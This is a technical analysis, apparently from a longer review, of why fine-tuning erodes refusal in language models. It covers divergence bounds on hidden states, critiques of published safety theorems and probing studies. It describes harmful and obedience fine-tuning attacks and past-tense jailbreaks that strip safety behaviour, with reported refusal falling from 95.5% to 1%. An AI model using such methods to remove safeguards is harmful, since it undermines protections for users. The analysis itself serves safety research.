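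Suppose instead that fine-tuning merges the two score distributions, lowering the harmful mean from 4 to 0.5 and leaving the benign mean at 0. With the threshold still at 2, the model refuses 6.7% of harmful prompts and 2.3% of benign ones. To a user, this looks much like the model whose scores all fell by 3. But AUROC is now 0.638 and the half-divergence is only 0.197, so no threshold could make the two refusal rates differ by more than 0.197. A developer could repair the shifted model by moving its threshold, but repairing the merged model would require different hidden states.

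The result depends on the readout belonging to H. Suppose benign scores have mean 0, while half of the harmful prompts have scores around 4 and the other half around −4, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold rule has a refusal gap of only 0.47. A readout that refuses whenever the score is more than 2 away from zero has a gap of 0.93. This readout is not a threshold rule, so it doesn't contradict Result 1. But a researcher who assumed it was one would wrongly conclude that the model could not selectively refuse most harmful prompts.

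Some evidence supports treating the readout as a simple linear rule. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction, which suggests that moving hidden states along one line can control refusal. Their quick measure of refusal adds up the probabilities of typical opening tokens, such as "I" for the Gemma models, immediately after the prompt. However, the measured layer is often well below the output, and every layer in between can combine coordinates nonlinearly. Even at the last layer, the linear form is only approximate, because the probability of one opening token depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

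A larger class H makes the assumption more likely to hold but weakens the conclusion. If H contains every possible rule, the half-divergence is the total variation distance, and Result 1 holds for any readout that uses only the measured hidden state. But total variation is hard to estimate from samples, especially for hidden states with thousands of coordinates.

Models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt may draw a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. The readout therefore assigns each hidden state a probability of refusal rather than a yes or no. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper about detecting AI-written text, uses an inequality that covers this case. If a function takes values between 0 and 1, its averages on two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between them. The same argument works for a smaller class H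 if, for every cutoff *t* between 0 and 1, H contains the rule "the probability of refusal is above *t*". Linear rules meet this condition when the probability of refusal increases with a linear score.

### Result 2: drift limits the loss of separation

Let harmful drift be the half-divergence between the hidden states of harmful prompts in the original and fine-tuned models, and let benign drift be the same quantity for benign prompts. Let separation be the half-divergence between harmful and benign prompts within one model. Then

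separation after ≥ separation before − harmful drift − benign drift.

Fine-tuning can reduce the separation between harmful and benign prompts by at most the sum of the harmful drift and the benign drift. After fine-tuning, the rule in H that best separated the two kinds of prompt in the original model may output 1 less often on harmful prompts or more often on benign ones. The first change cannot exceed the harmful drift, and the second cannot exceed the benign drift. The rule still achieves the remaining difference, so the new separation is at least that large. This argument applies the triangle inequality for the H-divergence twice. Zhao and colleagues state that inequality in their paper on domain adaptation.

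If the original separation is 0.95, the harmful drift 0.10 and the benign drift 0.05, Result 2 guarantees a remaining separation of at least 0.80. In the running example, both drifts are 0.866, so the guaranteed minimum is −0.778. This bound is vacuous because the separation is a half-divergence, which cannot be negative. The actual separation has not changed. Result 2 ignores the direction in which the two groups move and subtracts both drifts even when the groups move together.

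The proof also shows that the advantage the best original rule retains after fine-tuning is a lower limit on the new separation, and that this limit is never below the one from Result 2. A researcher who has the fine-tuned model and some labelled prompts can measure that advantage directly with a frozen probe instead of subtracting the drifts. In the running example, the frozen threshold still has an advantage of 0.159, and a newly trained threshold would recover the full 0.954. Subtracting the drifts is useful mainly when they are limited in advance. For example, if a training method kept both drifts below 0.1, a researcher would know before testing that the separation would fall by no more than 0.2.

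### Result 3: drift and readout changes limit the loss of refusal

If fine-tuning leaves the readout unchanged and the readout belongs to H, then

fall in harmful refusal ≤ harmful drift.

The same rule in H applies to both sets of hidden states, so its refusal rate can differ between them by at most half their divergence. For the same reason, the refusal rate on benign prompts can rise by at most the benign drift.

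In the running example, the guarantees weaken as the scores fall further, even though the actual separation stays at its original value of 0.954 after every shift.

| Fall in every score | Drift of each kind of prompt | Separation guaranteed by Result 2 | Harmful refusal guaranteed by Result 3 | Actual harmful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.560 | 78% | 93% |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.189 | 59% | 84% |
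| 2 | 0.683 | None | 29% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.866 | None | 11% | 16% |

Result 2 no longer guarantees any separation once the scores have fallen by about 1.28, though the model still refuses 76% of harmful prompts at that point. Result 3 remains informative for larger falls. When the scores have fallen by 3, it limits the drop in refusal of harmful prompts to at most 87 percentage points, and the actual drop is 82.

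Drift in this sense compares whole distributions, so it can be zero even if every prompt's hidden state changes. For example, if fine-tuning swapped the hidden states of requests about weapons with those of requests about fraud, the drift on harmful prompts would be zero. An unchanged readout would still refuse the same share of harmful prompts, but not necessarily the same ones.

Fine-tuning usually does change the readout, because it usually adjusts the layers above the measured one. The loss of refusal then has two parts. Imagine first giving the fine-tuned model's hidden states to the original readout. Refusal can fall at this step by no more than the harmful drift. Then replace the original readout with the new one. Refusal can fall further by at most the share of harmful prompts that the original readout would refuse and the new one accepts, given the same hidden states. Calling this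 share the readout term gives

fall in harmful refusal ≤ harmful drift + readout term.

Published bounds contain a similar pair of terms. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version of the Ben-David bound that adds total variation to the average difference between the source and target labelling functions. For refusal, the original and new readouts replace the labelling functions. If both readouts belong to H, one can also measure their disagreement on the original hidden states and use the smaller value. Zhao and colleagues' upper bound has the same choice between the two domains.

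No distance between hidden states controls the readout term. In the running example, suppose the scores stay at their original means of 4 and 0 and fine-tuning raises the threshold from 2 to 5. Harmful refusal falls to 15.9% and benign refusal to practically zero, as they did when the scores fell by 3. The drift is now zero, and the readout term of 0.819 accounts for the whole loss. Something similar can happen in real models. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B so that hidden states there could not drift, and harmful fine-tuning of the other layers still reduced refusal to 1% or less.

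Researchers can estimate the readout term by passing the fine-tuned model's hidden states through the original model's upper layers and comparing the replies. But anyone who can do this can also give the fine-tuned model the same harmful prompts and count its refusals. The same is true of anyone who can estimate λ.

### From AUROC to separation

Studies of hidden states usually report a probe's AUROC rather than a half-divergence. An AUROC value does imply a minimum half-divergence. Take one probe, and let *D* be the largest difference, over its possible thresholds, between the share of harmful prompts it flags and the share of benign prompts it flags. If a threshold flags a share *x* of benign prompts, it flags at most *x* + *D* of harmful ones, and never more than all of them. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the harmful share against the benign share as the threshold varies.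 It is therefore at most the area under the smaller of *x* + *D* and 1, which gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + *D* − ½*D*².

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves this inequality for any score and any two distributions, with total variation in place of *D*, and shows that it can be exact. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) works through the same integral for images. Subtracting both sides from 1 turns the inequality into 1 − AUROC ≥ ½(1 − *D*)². If H contains every threshold on the probe's score, as the class of linear rules does for a linear probe, the half-divergence is at least *D*, and so

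half-divergence ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

An AUROC of 0.95 implies a half-divergence of at least 0.68. The minimum is 0.55 for an AUROC of 0.90, 0.29 for 0.75, and zero for 0.5. In the running example, the AUROC is 0.9977 before rounding, which implies a half-divergence of at least 0.93, close to the true value of 0.954.

A high AUROC on prompts outside the probe's training set is good evidence, apart from sampling error, that the two kinds remain separate, but a low AUROC does not prove that they have merged, because another rule in H might separate them better. Results 1 and 3 need estimates that are not too low, since underestimating separation or drift would make their limits too strict, and a trained probe tends to underestimate both. It is therefore much easier to show by probing that separation has survived than to show that selective refusal has become impossible.

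Lee and colleagues' measurements resemble the running example. After harmful fine-tuning, the AUROC of their frozen probes ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. But in 49 of the 72, the probes classified at most 60% of prompts correctly with their original thresholds, where guessing would get 50%. The further the average score had moved, the lower the accuracy at the original threshold tended to be (rank correlation −0.80).

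Lee and colleagues trained and tested those probes on the same prompts, which may have raised the AUROC values. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B that used separate prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942. By the conversion above, the half-divergence between harmful and benign prompts was still at least 0.41 to 0.66, depending on the layer and run.

In 12 runs on three of the six models, the refusal rate nevertheless fell from 95.5% to 1.0% on a standard set of harmful prompts and from 3.5% to zero on a set of benign prompts. A shared downward shift would reduce both rates, but the benign rate started too low for its fall to be much evidence of one. The probes also used different prompt sets, and a frozen probe is not the model's own readout. Still, the measurements show that the gap in refusal rates between harmful and benign prompts can shrink to about 0.01 while much more separation remains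 available.

### Other tokens and later steps

All three results assume that refusal depends only on the hidden state of the prompt's last token at the measured layer. The assumption is most plausible for a chat model that starts its reply immediately, since the first word often determines whether the reply is a refusal. Even then, later layers can use attention to collect information from earlier tokens, so if the last token's hidden states have merged at layer 15, the model may still recover the difference at layer 16.

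Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* that earlier tokens can influence refusal more than the last one. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a harmful question about making a bomb and a matching benign one about making a cake. They then copied hidden states from the harmful run into the benign one, at one token and three consecutive layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused to discuss the cake. Apart from the harmful word itself, the tokens just after it had the strongest effect, in the middle layers. The effect weakened over later tokens and partly recovered at the last one. The same pattern appeared across 40 pairs of prompts. Measuring only the last token could therefore miss much of what drives refusal.

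Another example is the separate harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found at the user's last word. They added a question to each prompt asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states of benign prompts along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction generally did not. Harmful and benign prompts might merge along the refusal direction at the last token but remain distinct along the harmfulness direction a few tokens earlier.

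A researcher could respond by measuring the hidden states of every prompt token at the chosen layer, which together determine the first token of the reply. For each later token, however, the model runs all its layers again, and the lower layers attend to the prompt's hidden states below the measured layer. Including those as well would justify the assumption, but Result 1 would then allow any refusal gap. The hidden states at the bottom of the model identify the words of the prompt, so some rule can always distinguish any harmful prompt from any benign one, and the half-divergence for the class of all rules is 1.

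The assumption is weakest for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 prompts to four open reasoning models. They sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five final answers for each chain. Answers that shared a chain of thought agreed on refusal much more than answers that shared only the prompt. In one case, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 complied almost fully when its chain of thought began with an attempt to work out how someone might commit identity theft, but refused in all 15 runs when the chain began with the observation that someone was asking how to commit it.

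A weaker form of Result 1 still holds despite this finding. The prompt determines how probable each chain of thought is, and therefore the overall probability of refusal. But that probability depends on many sampling steps, and there is little reason to expect a linear rule applied to one hidden state to reproduce it.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, demonstrated the problem in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They added the direction that distinguishes harmful from benign prompts to the hidden state at layer 10. When they added it once, refusal became more probable in the next few layers, but the effect had vanished by the output. When they added it at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of benign ones. This is a detailed study of a single model, and refusal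 may work differently in chat models without a chain of thought.

*HARC* (2026) reports that models recognise harmful content while they are writing it, including when their hidden states for the prompt gave no sign of recognition. If H contains only simple rules on the prompt's last hidden state, Result 1 does not cover refusals that begin partway through a reply.

### The same drift with different outcomes

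Results 1 to 3 limit the possible outcomes of fine-tuning but don't predict which one will occur. In the running example, the same amount of drift can accompany a collapse in refusals, a large increase in refusals or no change in behaviour. The table lists five possible effects of fine-tuning on the original model. In all of them, the separation between harmful and benign prompts stays at 0.954, and the AUROC of a probe that uses the original score stays at 0.998.

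| Effect of fine-tuning | Drift of each kind of prompt | Harmful refusal | Benign refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score falls by 3 | 0.866 | 16% | 0% |
| Every score rises by 3 | 0.866 | 100% | 84% |
| Hidden states move by 3 in a direction that doesn't affect the score | 0.866 | 98% | 2% |
| Every score falls by 3, and so does the threshold | 0.866 | 98% | 2% |
| Only the threshold changes, rising by 3 | 0 | 16% | 0% |

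For the sideways movement to count as drift, H must include linear rules that use directions other than the score, since the score alone would show no drift. Such movement is easy to imagine in a space with thousands of dimensions. A model that learns a new writing style or a medical vocabulary may represent every prompt differently without changing along the direction that controls refusal. Drift with a compensating change in the readout is also plausible, because fine-tuning adjusts many layers together.

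If the readout has not changed and the harmful drift is 0.05, refusal of harmful prompts cannot have fallen by more than five percentage points, but a drift of 0.866 allows almost any outcome. Predicting the loss of refusal from a large drift also requires knowing which way the hidden states tend to move relative to the readout, and how the readout itself tends to change. Both depend on the training data and method, and can be learned only through experiments on real models.

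## Published theory linking divergence to safety

Several published theories relate a distance between distributions to the safety of language models. The distance may be between prompts, replies, or a model's weights before and after training. For fine-tuning, the most useful theorem would bound how far the hidden states of harmful prompts can move, because Result 2 would then bound the loss of separation and Result 3 the loss of refusal.

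### Jailbreaks as a change of domain

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that a safety-trained model answers it, for example by phrasing it in the past tense. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, treat jailbreaking as a domain adaptation problem. The source is the harmful prompts from safety training, the target is the jailbreak prompts, and the error rate is the share of prompts that get a harmful reply. Their informal version of the Ben-David bound uses the divergence between the model's internal representations of the two sets of prompts.

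Wang and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones, using 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary examples in a small run and 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary examples in a large one. Even the small run taught the model to refuse plain harmful requests, but it generalised poorly to four kinds of jailbreak. They then plotted the hidden states at layer 22 along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Plain harmful prompts formed a group apart from ordinary ones, while jailbreak prompts mixed with the ordinary ones. In two models whose training had acted directly on internal representations, the jailbreak prompts lay closer to the plain harmful ones, and those models also resisted jailbreaks better.

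Wang and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a large divergence. They did not estimate the divergence or λ, so the value of the bound is unknown. The plots also mix two comparisons. The distance between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts corresponds to the divergence in the bound. The overlap between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts concerns how separable those two groups are, which limits selective refusal through Result 1. However, groups that overlap in a plot may still be separable along a direction that the plot omits.

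Jailbreaks fit the theory better than fine-tuning does because they change the prompts but not the model, so Result 3 applies without a readout term. If a model refuses 95% of plain harmful prompts and 40% of jailbreak prompts, the half-divergence between the two sets must be at least 0.55 for any class of rules that contains the readout. Every effective jailbreak therefore comes with a large divergence, so finding a large divergence does not explain why a jailbreak worked.

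Wang and colleagues also argue that their models have enough knowledge to resist jailbreaks but often fail to use it. When they sampled up to 128 replies to each prompt and counted only the best, attack success fell by 60% on average, and to below 10% for two of the four jailbreaks. This test is generous, because even if each reply had only an independent 1.8% chance of being safe, a set of 128 would contain at least one safe reply nine times out of ten. The result therefore shows that safe replies remain possible, but the hidden states might only weakly encode the difference between a jailbreak and an ordinary request.

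### Alignment training as divergence estimation

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, study the training that creates refusal. They show that several methods of preference training estimate a divergence between two distributions of prompts with replies, one containing the chosen replies and the other the rejected ones. The argument relies on a standard fact about f-divergences, a family that includes total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each f-divergence is the largest value, over all permitted functions *T*, of

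average of *T* on chosen pairs − average of *f*\*(*T*) on rejected pairs,

where *f*\* is a fixed function that depends on the divergence. For total variation, *f*\*(*T*) is simply *T*, and *T* must stay between −½ and ½. The expression is then a difference between two averages, much like the H-divergence.

*f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the same researchers, shows how preference training builds *T* from the model itself. A reply's probability under the model in training is divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. The logarithm of this ratio is multiplied by a constant, and an increasing function converts the result into *T*. Minimising the training loss maximises the expression above, and the lowest achievable loss is minus the divergence.

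Different training methods yield different divergences. Haldar and colleagues match KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad, with total variation. They match BCO, which trains a classifier on such replies, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and DPO with a divergence of its own. They also propose KLDO, a new method based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The chosen and rejected replies come from the training data, so the divergence between them does not depend on the model. Fine-tuning the model on other data leaves this divergence unchanged, though the model's estimate of it may get worse. The divergence therefore cannot show whether the model still refuses. The follow-up paper extends the idea to reinforcement learning by comparing replies that earn above-average and below-average rewards. No reply to a given prompt can be in both groups, so the two distributions never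 overlap, and their divergence is at its maximum whether the model is safe or unsafe.

Haldar and colleagues also argue that a model trained in this way implicitly classifies prompts as safe or harmful, which explains why the hidden states of safe and harmful prompts are separated after alignment. They recommend training on data that contrast compliance with refusal, rather than on ordinary preference data, because the sharper contrast should strengthen the classification. Result 1 supports part of this explanation, since selective refusal requires such separation.

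However, alignment training may only enlarge an existing difference between how a model represents safe and harmful prompts. In plots by Haldar and colleagues, the two kinds of prompt overlap in the Qwen2.5 base model and lie apart in the safety-trained version. But Lee and colleagues found that probes separate them well in pretrained models. Both findings can be correct if the difference exists before alignment but is too small, relative to other variation, to appear in a plot.

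Haldar and colleagues measure separation by the Bhattacharyya distance, which for distributions *p* and *q* is

*D* = −ln Σ √(*pq*).

It is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. They found that models with a larger distance resisted attacks better, and they call the distance a statistically significant indicator of safety. A summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes puts the correlation with attack success on SALAD, a benchmark of harmful prompts, at −0.82. It also gives these results for one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, after four kinds of preference training:

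| Training method | Bhattacharyya distance | Attack success, SALAD | Attack success, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 59.1% | 4.6% |
| KTO | 4.25 | 56.9% | 1.0% |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| BCO | 11.77 | 45.4% | 0.6% |

If these figures are right, lack of separation is unlikely to limit refusal in this model. By a standard inequality, total variation is at least 1 − e^(−*D*), so even the smallest distance in the table implies a total variation of at least 0.98. Result 1 would then permit almost perfect selective refusal in all four versions, yet roughly half of the SALAD attacks succeeded. One possible reason is that SALAD prompts produce different hidden states from the harmful prompts used to measure the distance, as jailbreaks seemed to do in Wang and colleagues' plots. Another is that the training methods that push the groups further apart also produce a better readout.

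The correlation also comes from comparing models aligned by different methods, whereas a monitor for fine-tuning would have to track one model over time. In Lee and colleagues' before-and-after measurements, much of the separation remained when refusal was lost.

### Substitute safety data

Someone who fine-tunes a model can try to preserve refusal by mixing safety examples into the new data. Developers rarely publish the safety examples they used, so the person fine-tuning usually has to substitute others. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting loss of safety by the distance between the original safety data and the substitute.

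Chen and colleagues study fine-tuning that minimises the loss on the new task plus *w* times the loss on the substitute data. (They call this weight λ, but it is unrelated to the joint error term.) They define the safety gap, *G*, as the fine-tuned model's average loss on the original safety data minus the lowest possible average. *G* equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original safety replies and the fine-tuned model's replies to the same prompts.

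Their Theorem 1 leaves the constants unspecified. Tracing them through the proof gives

*G* ≤ 2*C*/*w* + 4*C* × TV(prompts) + 4*C* × TV(replies) + KL(replies).

TV(prompts) is the total variation between the original and substitute prompts. The other two distances are between the original and substitute replies, averaged over the original prompts. The proof splits *G* into three differences. The first is the change in the fine-tuned model's loss between the original and substitute data, which the total variation terms bound. The second is the gap between the fine-tuned model and the best possible model on the substitute data. The fine-tuned model cannot do much worse there, because otherwise the best model would have scored better on the training objective. The third is the difference between the best losses achievable on the two datasets.

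*C* limits the logarithms of the model's reply probabilities. As printed, the assumption only requires them to be at most *C*, which is trivial because a probability never exceeds 1. The proof requires their absolute values to be at most *C*, so that no reply has a probability below e^(−*C*). This makes *C* very large for long replies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of at most 1 in 32,000¹⁰⁰. *C* is therefore at least 100 × ln 32,000, or about 1,037. A total variation of only 0.01 between the original and substitute prompts then adds 41 to the bound.

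Chen and colleagues do not translate *G* into refusal, which is necessary to judge whether 41 is large. Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation by Kullback-Leibler divergence, implies that the refusal rate on the original safety prompts is at most √(*G*/2) below the rate in the original replies. A gap of 0.02 limits this shortfall to 10 percentage points, but a gap of 2 or more guarantees nothing. A bound of 41 therefore does not limit the loss of refusal, even though the two sets of prompts are nearly the same.

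Total variation also does not reflect meaning. "How do I build a bomb?" and "How do I make a bomb?" count as entirely different prompts, so two finite datasets with no prompt in common have a total variation of 1, even if every prompt in one paraphrases a prompt in the other.

Theorem 2 bounds how much adding safety data can reduce performance on the new task. The bound is *w* times a sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences over the prompts that occur in both the new data and the substitute safety data. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero, so adding the safety data does not reduce performance on the new task. The proof assumes that one set of weights can produce the ideal replies to both kinds of prompt. Real fine-tuning often violates this assumption, since training on ordinary instructions can change how a model answers harmful prompts that the new data never contained.

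Theorem 1 also doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning without safety data, because the term 2*C*/*w* grows without limit as *w* approaches zero. Theorem 3 does. It considers fine-tuning that keeps the weights within a distance *r* of the original weights, and proves that

*G* after ≤ *G* before + *Lr*,

where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss on the original safety data can change as the weights move within that distance. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, this gives a real guarantee about refusal when *Lr* is small. But *L* already describes how sensitive safety is to fine-tuning, and finding it requires the original safety data and knowledge of every model in the permitted region.

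The paper's experiments did not involve refusal. Chen and colleagues first trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 20,000 examples from Orca, a collection of general instructions with GPT-4 replies, and treated these as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the model on other tasks with LoRA. For substitute data, they compared two versions of Alpaca that had the same prompts but took their replies from either GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model. The GPT-4 version better preserved performance on Orca at every weighting they tried. This agrees with the idea that substitute replies should resemble the originals, but it shows only that a model retains what it learned from general instructions. Restricting how far the model's parameters could move also kept the loss on Orca low, but it harmed performance on the new task more.

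In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) apply the bound to real safety training. The model writes safety-related prompts and replies to them, and this synthetic data substitutes for the original data. They show that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and synthetic data is the divergence between the prompts plus the average divergence between the replies. They argue that the first term is small because the prompts are semantically similar, though their similarity measure does not estimate the divergence. They argue that the second is small because large models can fit their training data.

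They tested four models on five tasks covering mathematics, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. Synthetic safety data made up a tenth of the training examples. The table gives the share of unsafe replies to prompts from four safety datasets, averaged over the tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Synthetic data |
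|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data are published. Mixing in those data gave 0.6%, about the same as the synthetic data. The choice of substitute matters, since BeaverTails made three of the models much less safe than using no safety data.

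The theorem does not explain these results, though. Synthetic data at a tenth of the mixture corresponds to *w* = 1/9, which makes the first term of the bound 18*C*, or more than 18,000 for replies of 100 tokens. The bound therefore does not rule out a complete loss of refusal in the experiments where the method worked. Fang and colleagues also filter the prompts and replace the model's unsafe replies with revised ones, so their training data no longer follow the distribution in the theorem. They found that these revised examples improved safety, and suggest that the examples can make a fine-tuned model safer than the original.

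### Curvature in weight space

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of safety to the geometry of the model's weights. Its theorem gives a lower bound on the damage fine-tuning does under certain conditions, whereas Chen and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound.

They measure damage by the fall in the average log-probability of ideal replies to safety prompts. Assuming that the original model's replies are ideal, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' replies. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, it is approximately

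damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ*F*Δθ.

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of replies. If safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, an unrelated update should do little harm. In a model with 3 billion weights, on average only one 30-millionth of a random update's squared length lies along any given set of 100 directions. Springer and colleagues ask why ordinary fine-tuning nevertheless damages safety so often.

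Their answer has three conditions. Let *g* be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights, (∇*g*)*g* the rate at which *g* changes along its own direction, and *P* the projection onto the most sensitive directions of *F*.

1. Sensitivity is concentrated. A few eigenvalues of *F* are large, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
2. Fine-tuning starts in a harmless direction, so ‖*Pg*‖ ≤ ε.
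3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions, so ‖*F*^½*P*(∇*g*)*g*‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved by approximately −*tg* + ½*t*²(∇*g*)*g*. The −*tg* term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions because of the second condition. The *t*² term does contribute because of the third condition, so movement in those directions grows with *t*². Damage grows with the square of this movement, and therefore with *t*⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, so safety could appear stable at first and then fail quickly.

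This rate does not follow from the paper's two main theorems alone. The first contains an error term proportional to the cube of the total movement, and therefore to *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is very small. The second guarantees movement in the sensitive directions only after *t* exceeds 2ε/γ, because the small initial overlap could temporarily cancel the effect of the curvature. The fourth-power rate requires further control over both the error term and the initial overlap.

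Even if the rate holds, damage in this sense need not mean lost refusal. If a fine-tuned model replaces "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" with "I won't assist with this request", the divergence between its old and new replies can be large even though it still refuses. A lower limit on divergence like Springer and colleagues' therefore cannot prove that refusal fails. An upper limit like Chen and colleagues' can restrict how much refusal is lost, because Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a small divergence means a small loss.

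The main experiments test parts of the theory but not the growth of damage over time. For the first condition, Springer and colleagues estimated *F* separately for each weight matrix from the gradients on 100 safe replies, and found a few large eigenvalues followed by a steep decline. They had compressed each gradient to 4,096 dimensions, and a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was inevitable. They did not measure the curvature in the third condition, and describe doing so as computationally prohibitive.

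They also calculated an overlap score, which puts the actual weight change into the formula Δθᵀ*F*Δθ. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the replies to 520 harmful prompts from 1 to 5. Six of the datasets are shown here, along with the scores before fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
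|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

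With full fine-tuning, the overlap score generally distinguished damaging datasets from less damaging ones, but it missed the Alpaca examples that the researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Calculating the score requires the weight change, so a developer can use it as a warning before safety testing but only after fine-tuning.

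Springer and colleagues describe degradation as structurally inevitable under their conditions and write that all fine-tuning in their experiments increased harmfulness. The table shows two exceptions, both for Llama-3.2-3B, whose harmfulness score went from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on either summaries or mathematics. Training on the same mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63. The conditions may hold for Qwen3-1.7B and not for Llama-3.2-3B, but checking this would require measuring the curvature.

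Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on mathematics problems without safety data in a longer training run. The share of unsafe replies on one jailbreak benchmark rose from 10.5% to 21.5% in the first 3,000 steps, but only to 22.9% by step 7,000. This levelling off means that the fourth-power rate cannot be extrapolated to a whole training run. It does not refute the rate, which applies only to an initial period of unknown length.

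### What a limit on hidden states would require

None of these theories bounds how far fine-tuning can move the hidden states of harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues compare different prompts in one model, and Haldar and colleagues' theorem compares replies in a dataset. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3 comes closest to a guarantee for ordinary fine-tuning, but it bounds the change in replies rather than in hidden states.

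One can derive a limit on hidden states from the same restriction on the weights, with two further assumptions. Suppose the weights move by at most *r*, and that the hidden state of every harmful prompt moves by at most *K* times as far as the weights. For a linear rule whose weights have total length 1, no prompt's score can then change by more than *Kr*. A prompt can cross the rule's threshold only if its original score was within *Kr* of it. If the density of the original scores never exceeds *m* in any direction, then

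harmful drift ≤ *mKr*.

In the running example, scores have a standard deviation of 1, so *m* is 0.40 along the score. If *Kr* is 0.5, the harmful drift along the score is at most 0.20. Lowering every score by 0.5 produces a drift of 0.197, which is close to that limit. The bound needs the assumption about density because, if the scores of all harmful prompts lay within 0.01 of one another, a shift of 0.02 could move them all across a threshold and produce the maximum drift of 1.

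A developer can choose *r*, but *K* and *m* are properties of the model. Estimating *m* requires only the original model and a large sample of harmful prompts, although hidden states have thousands of directions to check. *K* is harder to estimate because it must hold for every set of weights that fine-tuning could reach. Even if both were known, the limit would not control the readout term.

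## Do harmful and benign prompts merge? Probing studies

No published theorem limits how far fine-tuning can move hidden states, so only measurements can show whether those of harmful and benign prompts merge. Most probing studies have found that they remain separate after a model stops refusing. The one report of complete merging is about a model that appears to have stopped working altogether.

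### An early result from Llama 2

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared the two ten-example attacks from Qi and colleagues, one using harmful answers and the other teaching absolute obedience. Both raised the average harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies from about 1 to about 4.5 on a 5-point scale.

Leong and colleagues then tested frozen probes at every layer. For each probe, they took the average last-token hidden state of harmful prompts in the original model and subtracted the average for benign prompts. A prompt's score is its position along the resulting direction. They wrote 110 harmful prompts, took the same number of benign ones from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and kept half of the combined set for testing. They also tested the probes on harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and benign ones from Dolly.

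In the original model, the probes worked well from about layer 14 of 32 upwards. After the obedience training, they worked about as well as before at every layer. After the harmful training, they still worked well in the middle layers, but their performance dropped sharply above layer 19. Leong and colleagues conclude that harmful examples disrupt the model's recognition of harmful prompts in its upper layers, while obedience training leaves it intact.

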